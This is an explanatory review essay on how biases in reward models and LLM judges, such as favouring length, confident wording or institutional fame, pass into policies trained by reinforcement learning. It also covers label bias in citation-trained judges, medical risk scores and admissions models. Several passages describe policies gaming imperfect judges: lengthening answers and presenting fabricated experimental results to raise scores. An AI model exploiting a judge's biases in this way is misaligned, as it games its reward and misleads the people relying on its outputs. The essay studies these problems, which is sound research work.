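# How Biases in Reward Models and LLM Judges Pass into Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

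## How a judge's scores train a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics or programming, a short program can score an answer by comparing its final number with the known solution or by running the code. Much professional work can't be checked this way, so developers use another model to score the answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and any model whose scores serve as the reward is called a judge, regardless of how it is built.

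*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes such a system for medicine. The policy conducts a consultation, and a second language model judges whether it satisfies each clause in a list. Each clause has a weight between −10 and 10. If a patient reports chest pain, for example, one clause might give 8 points for asking how long the pain has lasted. Another might subtract 6 points for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. The training program combines these judgments into a reward between 0 and 1, and replies that score highly become more frequent. If the judge also gives points to replies that merely sound thorough, those may become more frequent too, though how much this happens is disputed.

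Doctors and lawyers could in principle do the scoring themselves, but the number of answers is an obstacle. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, with a batch of 1,024 at each step, in about 120 hours. This comes to more than a million scored answers, or over ten thousand an hour. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent.

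### Kinds of judge

The classic judge is the reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. Developers fit it to pairs of answers to the same question, in which an annotator has marked the better one. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

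Here r is the score. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent probability of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives it 88. Fitting the model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices in the data, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This expression does not distinguish the reason for a choice from features that merely correlate with it. If annotators chose the better-argued answer, and that answer also tended to be longer, a model that rewards length will fit the data fairly well.

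A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge without this fitting. The developer gives it the question, one or two answers and written instructions, and it writes an assessment that ends in a verdict or a grade. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, evidently because its designers expected these to bias the judge. Developers can train an LLM judge further on labelled examples, as Liu and colleagues did with judges that grade answers from 0 to 9.

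The medical judge above is a rubric verifier. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one particular prompt, and the verifier decides on each criterion separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning the decisions into one reward. In words:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights), ignoring minus signs

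If a reply earns the 8-point clause, misses the 5-point clause and avoids the 6-point fault, its score is (8 + 6) / 19, or 0.74. Scoring each item separately gives the judge less to decide at once, but a model still makes every decision. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges can still credit a criterion after experimenters remove the required information from the answer.

### From expert outcome to policy

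For expert work, developers can take their labels from expert outcomes, which are existing recorded results of expert activity, such as citation counts, acceptances, rulings or clinicians' ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train a judge and then a policy. From 2.1 million scientific papers, they formed 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and labelled the paper with markedly more citations in each pair as the better one. They then trained the judge to predict the label from titles and abstracts, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Finally, they trained the policy to propose a follow-up idea to a given paper. The policy wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared each with all the others, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

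Bias can enter at every step. Citations may differ systematically from merit, which is label bias. Converting them into pairs can both remove and add bias. Matching papers by field and date stops the judge from learning that large fields collect more citations, but restricting it to titles and abstracts means it assesses research by how the authors present it. In training, the judge picks up whatever shortcuts predict the label, on top of any leanings the underlying language model already had. Tong and colleagues' best judge agreed with the citation labels on 82.7 per cent of test pairs, but that figure doesn't show whether the disagreements were random or systematic.

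Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a policy's outputs move steadily further from the judge's training text as the policy trains, so the judge has to extrapolate. A judge trained on published abstracts ends up scoring machine-written proposals, and testing it on published abstracts may not show how well it scores those proposals.

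### How scores change the policy

Tong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical problems. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64, Liu and colleagues groups of 8.
2. The judge scores every answer in the group.
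3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. An update makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the text of answers with a negative advantage less so, with a limit on how much any one update can gain from a large change.

The policy then answers new prompts in its altered state, and the round repeats.

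Because the mean is subtracted, a judge that is equally generous to all answers doesn't change their advantages. The size of the gap between answers also matters little. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.2 produce the same advantages as scores of 3, 3, 3 and 9: −0.58 for each of the three lower answers and +1.73 for the highest. A slight bias in the judge can therefore determine which of several nearly equal answers the policy learns from. *MetaRubric* reports a related result for rubrics, where correcting a mistaken award can reverse an answer's advantage.

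Left to itself, a policy may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Many developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. A smaller β weakens the penalty on changes to the policy, which makes the optimisation stronger. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, while Liu and colleagues set it to zero because they saw no benefit from the penalty. The penalty discourages any change in the policy's answers, including improvements.

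Best-of-N sampling uses a judge without altering the policy at all. The model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection still shifts the distribution of answers, by an amount that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute as

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. It offers a cheap preview of what optimisation against a judge might bring. The preview is weaker evidence than a trained policy, because selection can only pick from what the original model already writes.

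### Bias and random error

A judge can be wrong without being biased. Suppose two judges score many pairs of legal answers, where the answers in each pair have equal merit but one is longer. The first judge adds a full point to the long answer's score or subtracts one at random, while the second always adds a fifth of a point. The first judge makes the larger error on every pair, but over thousands of pairs its errors favour short answers about as often as long ones, so their effects on the policy largely cancel. The second judge's errors always favour the long answer, so they keep pushing the policy towards length.

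Random error also makes optimisation less effective. Gao and colleagues consider the case where a score is true quality plus independent noise. Part of the optimisation then selects responses whose scores were raised by noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while data from AI judges are low-noise and high-bias. By that rule, replacing human annotators with a model makes both the scores and any bias in them more consistent.

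*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in testable terms, as a systematic shift in a judge's verdicts when something irrelevant to the task changes and the quality of the answers stays fixed. The paper separates bias from mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, such as accepting that the square root of 36 is 7. This distinction is harder to maintain in training than on a test set, because a recurring gap in knowledge rewards the same kind of false claim each time and so influences the policy as consistently as a preference for long answers does.

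The biases that researchers most often report are these:

- Length: a longer answer scores higher though it is no better.
- Format: headings, bold type or paragraph breaks raise the score.
- Agreement with the user, or sycophancy: an answer scores higher for endorsing what the user already believes.
- Confidence: a flat assertion outscores a hedged one, whichever is right.
- Model family: the judge scores text from its own or related models higher.
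- Demographic stereotype: the score changes when only the cues to gender or race have changed.

The direction of a bias varies from judge to judge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older one favoured wordy answers, as the textbook account would predict. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to counter that bias, favoured concise answers instead and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. On other question sets, all five preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge to the same answer with one, and accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer was hedged. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the LLM judges it tested favoured longer answers, but one, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured shorter ones. The judges did not always prefer answers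 from their own model family. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers score higher partly because they contain real information, which is not a fault in the judge. Because these studies test judges on fixed sets of answers, they don't show how much of a bias a policy would acquire in training.

### Early results and the present dispute

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect judge. Because human labels were expensive, they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against those. As optimisation continued, the policies' scores from the 6-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. A year later Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long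 Way to Go*, traced much of the gain in reward to length. On one question-answering dataset, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2 per cent of the rise in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. On a dataset of technical questions, 53 per cent remained. On the first dataset, a model trained to maximise length alone beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for a model trained on the learned reward. These are early results from small models, and the comparisons relied on LLM judges that may themselves favour length. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since examined the role of data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons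 used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Optimising further than the data support risks over-optimisation.

Researchers disagree about what these results imply. Advocates of training judges on expert outcomes regard citations, rulings and clinical ratings as a large, usable record of expert judgement, which a judge can learn from and then teach to a language model. Critics reply that the record contains the experts' prejudices as well as their skill. Others argue that optimisation itself makes whatever the judge favours more frequent, whether or not the judge has good reason to favour it. Still others blame weak judges and expect a more accurate one to be enough, but Liu and colleagues found that a judge's performance on a fixed test set was a poor guide to its effect in training. The main disagreements are about whether a judge can pass on traits that nobody can see in the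 training material, how biased scores affect reasoning in fields such as medicine and law, whether an audit can find the bias, and whether a correction removes the bias or pushes the policy towards a different one.

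## The case for training judges on expert outcomes

Academic fields have recorded their experts' decisions for decades, and the records cost little to reuse. Back issues of a journal show which articles its editors accepted, and citation databases show which papers other researchers used. Tong and colleagues see in such records the standard of taste that the philosopher David Hume described, which emerges from "the joint verdict of qualified judges". They argue that good judgement about research is scarce because it takes years to acquire and most experts have it only in a few specialised areas. Hiring annotators to supply it is expensive, and an individual annotator's preference can't stand in for the community preference that the developer wants. Citations already provide a very large record of the community's view. Tong and colleagues call training on records of this kind reinforcement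 learning from community feedback.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that prompting is not enough to teach a model the standards of peer review. Individual reviewers barely agree with each other. A meta-analysis they cite, covering 48 studies, put agreement at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet journals taken together sort work into fairly stable tiers, so thousands of noisy decisions must reflect some consistent standards. They doubt that anyone can write those standards down as instructions for a model: "Tacit standards do not survive the channel of explicit instruction." On this view, a model has to learn them from examples of past decisions.

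To test this, they reduced published articles from eight social sciences to short pitches that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They then fine-tuned models to predict which of four prestige tiers each pitch's journal belonged to, using only about 2,100 to 5,600 training pitches per field. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In management, the best fine-tuned model reached 59.2 per cent. Eleven leading models, prompted without fine-tuning, averaged 31.1 per cent, and six of them never put any pitch in the bottom tier. A majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6 per cent of the pitches where the vote was not tied.

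The comparison with the editors is weaker than it looks, because editors normally decide on full manuscripts and here they saw neither methods nor results. The fine-tuned models had also trained on thousands of pitches in the same format, with the answers attached. Their lead over prompted models shrank when Gong and colleagues showed some of the models two pitches at a time and asked which was better. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 84.3 per cent of pairs and the best prompted model in 78.7 per cent, a lead of under six points. On the four-tier task, the same fine-tuned model had led the best prompted one by 16 points. Apparently the prompted models could already put pitches in roughly the right order and mostly drew the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Reinforcement learning depends on the order, since GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same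 prompt. Gong and colleagues did not train a policy, so their result applies only to judging.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained a policy using a judge that had learned from citation counts. They paired papers from the preprint server arXiv and kept the pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30 per cent of the higher count. Physics supplied 83 per cent of the resulting 720,341 pairs and computer science about a tenth. The judge sees each paper's title, abstract and publication date, but gets no criteria for good research. It reasons in writing about each pair eight times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that correctly identify the more-cited paper.

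The test pairs had wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. A judge had to pick the right paper in both orders of presentation, so independent guesses would succeed a quarter of the time. The most accurate trained judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had only the prompt, scored 81.6. The trained judge was ahead in mathematics and physics, and GPT-5.4 in computer science. On this test, a strong model with no training on citations nearly matched the trained judge, which counts against the claim that prompting can't supply this kind of judgement. Training did clearly bring a much smaller model up to that level.

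Tong and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to material unlike the training pairs. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Pairs | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fields and years as the training papers | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
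| Online attention, as measured by Altmetric | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Biology preprints, a field absent from training | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

In a separate run, a judge trained only on computer science papers improved its accuracy on physics from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent, so training still helps in unfamiliar fields, though the gains are smaller. The conference test was much easier than ranking two decent papers, because each pair matched a submission from the top tenth of that year's scores with one from the bottom tenth. The median difference was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

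### What matching removes and what it leaves

Pairing papers from the same subfield and period removes the advantages of age and field size, but any other difference can still affect the label. One paper may be on a more fashionable topic, come from a famous laboratory, or have a better abstract.

The judge doesn't see authors' names, but abstracts often reveal who wrote them. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on a tool for extracting structured information from text. It correctly picked the Gemini report, and its written reasoning mentions "brand power". In another example, it correctly preferred a report on a large language model to a formally verified method from a narrower area. Tong and colleagues praise it for following the community's interests rather than overvaluing rigour in a niche. Both answers are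 sensible as citation forecasts, but if the judge were used to train a policy, the same reasoning would reward the policy for sounding like a large laboratory working on a popular subject.

Two further tests by Tong and colleagues address this worry. One used 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers, and the other used 245 pairs whose abstracts were close in meaning according to a text-similarity model. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the judge must have learned something besides institutional fame and broad topic. It may still use fame and topic when they differ, as they do in most of the training pairs. Neither test controls for writing style.

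Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) make a related criticism in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They argue that pairs of unrelated papers leave the judge sensitive to a topic's popularity and to how an abstract phrases its findings. They told a language model to extract the research goal and proposed idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers and to leave out the empirical results. Their judge reads a goal and an idea and predicts one of five levels of citations per year. It picked the exact level in 48.0 per cent of cases, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5, and came within one level in 90.6 per cent.

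Dividing by a paper's age does not correct for the size of its subfield, so a popular goal can still raise the predicted level. This matters less when the judge is used to train a policy, because GRPO compares ideas written for the same goal, and a bonus that the goal gives equally to all of them cancels out. A bonus for a fashionable method remains if only one of the ideas mentions it. Tong and colleagues' policy has more opportunity to exploit fashion because its prompt allows it to carry a paper's ideas into other domains, so one group can contain topics of very different popularity.

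Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, dispensed with matching and used raw citation counts. Their model reads a machine-learning paper, writes a review and gives a rating r from 1 to 10. It first learned to imitate human reviews of 16,861 submissions. GRPO then adjusted its ratings on 5,567 accepted papers, with a reward that depends on each paper's citation count c:

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c is above 150 and r is at least 7

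A rating of 8 earns 6.4 points for a paper with 50 citations and 10.4 points for one with 200. A paper with 10 citations has a target rating of 2, whether it is a dull paper from 2018 or a promising one from last year, and a rating of 7 earns 1 point.

Rasool and colleagues tested the model on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The rank correlation between its ratings and the papers' citations was 0.612. On the 1,000 most cited papers it was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings, though a sample chosen by later citations is weak evidence of how well the model would rate new submissions. Simple statistical baselines, built from data such as text similarity, topic, year, venue and author, also beat the reviewers on this sample, reaching 0.53. This suggests that much of a citation count has little to do with what reviewers assess.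 Normalising the reward by field and year raised the correlation with normalised citations only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.641, so using raw counts seems to have done limited harm, at least within machine learning.

### From judging ideas to writing them

Tong and colleagues trained their policies with a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge, which had scored 77.3 per cent on the main test. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025, the policy wrote eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. An idea that won five of its seven comparisons received a reward of 5/7. After training, the larger policy's ideas beat those of its starting model for 81.5 per cent of the test papers, and the smaller policy's for 76.5 per cent. Results were similar on papers from later in the year.

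Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided these contests by majority vote. They served as a reference judge, which evaluates a policy but takes no part in training it. Using the same prompt as the training judge, they predicted which of two papers would have the higher citation count if both appeared at the same time. Tong and colleagues justify the panel on the grounds that its vote agreed with the citation counts of real papers 84.4 per cent of the time. In another contest, the larger policy's ideas beat those of the same three models in 54.2 per cent of comparisons, up from 30.3 per cent before training.

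As a control, Tong and colleagues repeated the training with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, one that had never been trained on citation labels. The larger policy then beat its starting model 73.0 per cent of the time, 23 points above an even contest. Training the judge on citations added another 8.5 points. On the later papers, the ordinary judge accounts for 20.5 points and the citation training for 12.5. The citation labels helped, but most of the improvement could be obtained from a small model's existing preferences about what a good idea looks like.

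Kale and colleagues report a similar rise with their own judge. Their evaluation compares each generated idea with the published idea for the same goal and gives weight to how well cited the published idea was. By majority vote, the share of ideas rated as having impact rose from 30.66 per cent for the starting model to 51.66 per cent after reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate published ideas had lowered the share to 26.61 per cent. This supports using outcomes as a reward, since imitating typical published work does not teach a policy which ideas succeeded.

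In both studies, a policy learned to satisfy a community's preferences as represented by models. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trained each policy on one rater's preferences. Gu and colleagues gathered 400 research requests that people had submitted to an online service and had five language models write ideas for them, 2,000 in all. Two doctoral researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2, and three language models rated the same ideas in more detail. Gu and colleagues used each rater's scores to train a separate 27-billion-parameter judge, then used that judge to train a separate 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward was the judge's score for a neutrally reworded version of the idea, minus penalties for faults such as infeasibility, excessive length and presenting hoped-for results as established.

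The judges picked up differences between raters, especially between people and models. The judge trained on the first researcher's ratings put 76.6 per cent of idea pairs in that researcher's order, compared with 54.4 per cent for the judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings. For the second researcher, the figures were 80.0 per cent and 45.8 per cent, so the Haiku-trained judge did worse than guessing. The two researchers' judges were close to interchangeable, each ordering about 75 per cent of the other researcher's pairs correctly. The judges trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review, which complicates the comparison, but the result still casts doubt on using language models in place of researchers to evaluate ideas.

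Gu and colleagues also had the researchers compare ideas from the policies trained for them with GPT-4.1's, without knowing which was which. The first researcher preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17. These are the only human judgments of a trained policy's ideas among the results described here, and they are weak evidence, since a fair coin gives 19 or more heads in 30 tosses about one time in ten. The model raters also preferred the policies trained for them, in 56.6 to 68.4 per cent of 76 pairs each. For one model rater, the full policy won 51 of 76 comparisons against a version retrained without the personal judge, and 69 against a version retrained without the general quality penalties. As in Tong and colleagues' control run, a model's general sense of quality contributed more to the results than the labels the method was meant to rely on.

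Experts in a field may not share a verdict that a judge could learn. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. But on average, a model of the population's preferences did nearly as well as one adapted to each researcher, scoring 0.680 against 0.693 on a measure of accuracy weighted by confidence. When Fan and colleagues started the adaptation from Tong and colleagues' judge instead, the score was 0.644, better than with a general-purpose judge (0.583) and slightly worse than with one that follows a rubric (0.667). Each researcher had only ten test pairs, so the smaller differences mean little. A judge trained on citations seems to give a reasonable first guess at what a given expert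 will like, but it will be badly wrong about some experts.

### Predicting outcomes and deserving them

Tong and colleagues define the impact of a paper as the number of citations it can expect over its lifetime, and they define two abilities in terms of it:

judging = the probability of picking the paper with the higher expected impact

proposing = the average expected impact of the ideas a policy writes

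Citation counts allow a fairly direct estimate of the first. There is no data for the second, because nobody has carried out the policy's ideas, published the results and waited for citations. Tong and colleagues instead use the panel's votes, which are forecasts by models. They checked the models' accuracy on human papers and assumed it would be the same on machine-written ones.

A judge can have one ability without the other because its forecast may rest on anything that correlates with citations, whether or not it causes them. In one printed example, the judge correctly predicts that a software library for three-dimensional data will get more citations than a method for a single task. Researchers cite the library because they use it, and they use it because its developers built it well and maintained it. A policy can earn the same reward by proposing a library, without building or maintaining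 one. The abstracts it writes also report experiments that never took place. One claims that a proposed system for financial reasoning "reduces reasoning errors compared to static models". The starting model also did this, so reinforcement learning didn't introduce the problem, but a judge trained on the abstracts of finished papers is unlikely to mark it down.

Supporters can fairly reply that some of what predicts citations is real merit. In one contest between the trained policy and its starting model, GLM-5 voted for the trained policy's idea because researchers could adopt it by changing a reward function, without altering how a model is first trained. Being easy to build on makes an idea more valuable. Gemini 3 Pro also voted for the idea and called it, among other things, "better-branded". A win rate counts both votes equally, so readers can't tell from it how much of the policy's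 improvement is in the substance of its ideas rather than their presentation.

*ReviewGuard* provides limited evidence on this point, because its model produces reviews as well as ratings. Training on citations brought the ratings closer to later citation counts. In a blinded study of 40 submissions, its reviews scored 3.84 for factual accuracy, against 3.92 for the version trained only to imitate human reviewers. The sample is too small to show a decline, but there is no sign that the reviews improved along with the forecasts. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing on citations is circular, and they advise against using the model's score to accept or reject papers.

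The difficulty is smaller for a system like *TIGER*, which aims to please a particular researcher, because that researcher can say whether it succeeded. But Gu and colleagues accept that finding out whether the ideas are good would mean carrying out the proposed studies. Tong and colleagues suggest doing this for a subset of their policy's ideas. A convincing version would carry out studies based on ideas from the trained policy, its starting model, and a policy trained with the untrained judge, and have researchers assess the finished work without knowing where each idea came from.

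## The case that expert outcomes carry the experts' biases

Critics of training judges on expert outcomes accept that the records contain expertise, but object that a judge fitted to past decisions learns whatever produced them, including prejudice and unequal opportunity. They argue that getting better at predicting the record can therefore make the judge worse at recognising quality. The argument comes from statistics and predates language models. Researchers have recently tested it on models trained with a biased judge.

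### Label bias

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, define label bias as systematic error in the measurement of the outcome that one actually cares about. In the simplest form:

label = quality + b(Z) + noise

Here Z stands for features unrelated to quality, such as the fame of a paper's laboratory, b(Z) is how much they raise or lower the label, and the noise is random error. If b(Z) were the same for every item, it wouldn't change any rankings, so the harm comes from differences in b(Z) between items.

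Suppose a famous laboratory adds two points to a paper's citation label and an obscure one costs it two. One judge reads only the substance of a paper, and a second judge also recognises the laboratory. Developers fit both to the labels of these four papers:

| Paper | Quality | Laboratory | Label | Score from substance only | Score from substance and laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | famous | 8 | 6 | 8 |
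| B | 4 | famous | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | obscure | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 4 | obscure | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The first judge can't distinguish A from C, so its best prediction for both is their average label, 6. Its predictions miss every label by two points but match every paper's quality. The second judge predicts every label correctly, but it misses every paper's quality by two points and ranks B above C although C is better. A developer who compared the two judges on held-out labels would choose the second.

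In practice no judge reads substance perfectly, and a feature like the laboratory may carry some real information about quality. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a result for this general case. Let X be the features that both judges use, Z the extra ones, Y the quality and Y′ the label. If each judge makes the best possible prediction of the label from what it sees, adding Z changes the average squared error on quality by

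[E Var(Y′ | X) − E Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)

where Ŷ is the prediction that uses both X and Z. The bracket is the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. The last term measures whether, among items that look alike on X, the fuller prediction rises and falls with true quality. If it doesn't, every gain in predicting the label is a loss in predicting quality. In the table the bracket is 4 and the covariance is zero, so the squared error on quality goes from 0 to 4.

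The covariance can even be negative. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up that record where there are more police, so this person has probably offended less. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for this person, but wrongly imply more future crime. When the label differs from quality only by independent noise, however, more information generally helps. We can't tell which situation applies to a citation-trained judge from its accuracy on citation labels.

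### Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

Later work on label bias often returns to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial program used in American hospitals. The program gives patients a risk score so that hospitals can offer the neediest extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra help automatically. The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

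The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so an audit that compared scores with recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Because of this gap, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". They attribute the gap to obstacles such as transport and work, to lower trust in the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients.

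To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Black patients' share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They still consider cost a reasonable choice for the manufacturer to have predicted, since sicker patients cost more on average. Citations and acceptances are also reasonable choices, so a developer may see no reason to doubt them.

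Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of these data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 available variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. Choosing patients with the smaller model enrolled more people who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, whatever the programme's size. Both models were trained on the same biased label, so removing variables reduced the harm without requiring better data.

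### Admissions scores and expert-defined features

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, applied this idea to text. They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy, each with a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored every application from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as true quality, while acknowledging that they might already contain noise or bias. They then added bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same average amount, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. The experiment therefore shows how a model handles biased scores, but it isn't evidence that the officers' original scores were biased. A separate check found no significant gap between those scores for men and women with similar qualifications.

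Isley and colleagues first represented each application in the standard way, as a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a document and that people cannot interpret. Each embedding had about 1,000 numbers and left out any field that stated gender. A regression on those numbers could still tell men from women almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, was 99.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

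To measure bias, they had language models write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and details such as membership of a fraternity. The bias of a scoring model is the average difference between its scores for the two versions. They prove that for a model that predicts the biased label as well as its inputs allow,

bias = bias when trained on the true scores + 2b × d

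where d is how far the rewriting shifts the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. The injected bias reaches the predictions only to the extent that the inputs reveal gender. For the embeddings d was 0.91, so nearly all of it got through. The bias when b is zero was −0.64, slightly in favour of women, and at b = 2.5 the formula gives a male advantage of about 3.9 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The models' measured bias broadly followed this line. If the programme had admitted the top fifth by predicted score, the share of women would have fallen to almost nothing at the largest b, and the average true score of those admitted would have fallen too.

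After Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and pronouns with neutral ones, a model could still identify gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 81.3 per cent. Averaging each applicant's predictions over the male and female versions removed the measured bias by construction, but it admitted far fewer women than the method they prefer. With unbiased labels, the embedding models slightly favoured women, apparently because gender stood in for relevant qualities that the embeddings captured poorly. Averaging removed that effect.

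The method they favour replaces the embedding with a rubric. Working with the admissions staff, they listed 396 measures that officers consider relevant: 335 from transcripts, such as grades in calculus, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. Language models filled in the measures for every applicant, and a regression fitted to the same biased scores set the weights. Gender was hard to recover from these measures, with an AUC of 61.7 per cent. Measured bias stayed close to zero at every level of b, and the admitted classes had higher true scores and better gender balance than under any other method. As in the four-paper table, models that used embeddings predicted the biased label more accurately than the rubric model did, but the true score less accurately.

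The comparison favours the rubric somewhat, because the "true" scores came from officers using the scoring guide that Isley and colleagues based the rubric on. The researchers partly address this problem by also testing the models on first-year grades in quantitative courses, among students who enrolled in 2024. When they biased those grades in favour of men, the rubric models still picked students with higher actual grades than the embedding models did.

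Although a rubric keeps out biases that depend on features it omits, it does little about a biased weight on a feature it includes. In a further test, Isley and colleagues gave the artificial bonus to business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men, instead of to men directly. The rubric includes an applicant's major, so the regression gave it too much weight. Swapping names and pronouns still revealed no bias, but the true scores of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew and eventually dropped below those of classes chosen with embeddings.

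All of these results concern prediction. Isley and colleagues did not train a policy, and the applicants did not rewrite their applications to raise their scores. An admissions model also compares different people, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that every answer gets because of the person in the prompt cancels out. A gender bias can affect the policy only if the judge prefers one answer about a woman to another answer about the same woman.

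### Following a bias into a trained model

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) set up that situation in *From Constitutions to Control*. A model reads a description of a person and two job openings, then says which job suits the person better. One job is in an occupation where at least 90 per cent of American workers are women, and the other is in one where at most 10 per cent are. Each description comes in two versions that differ only in the name and pronouns. A model that ignores the name and pronouns will match the stereotype half the time.

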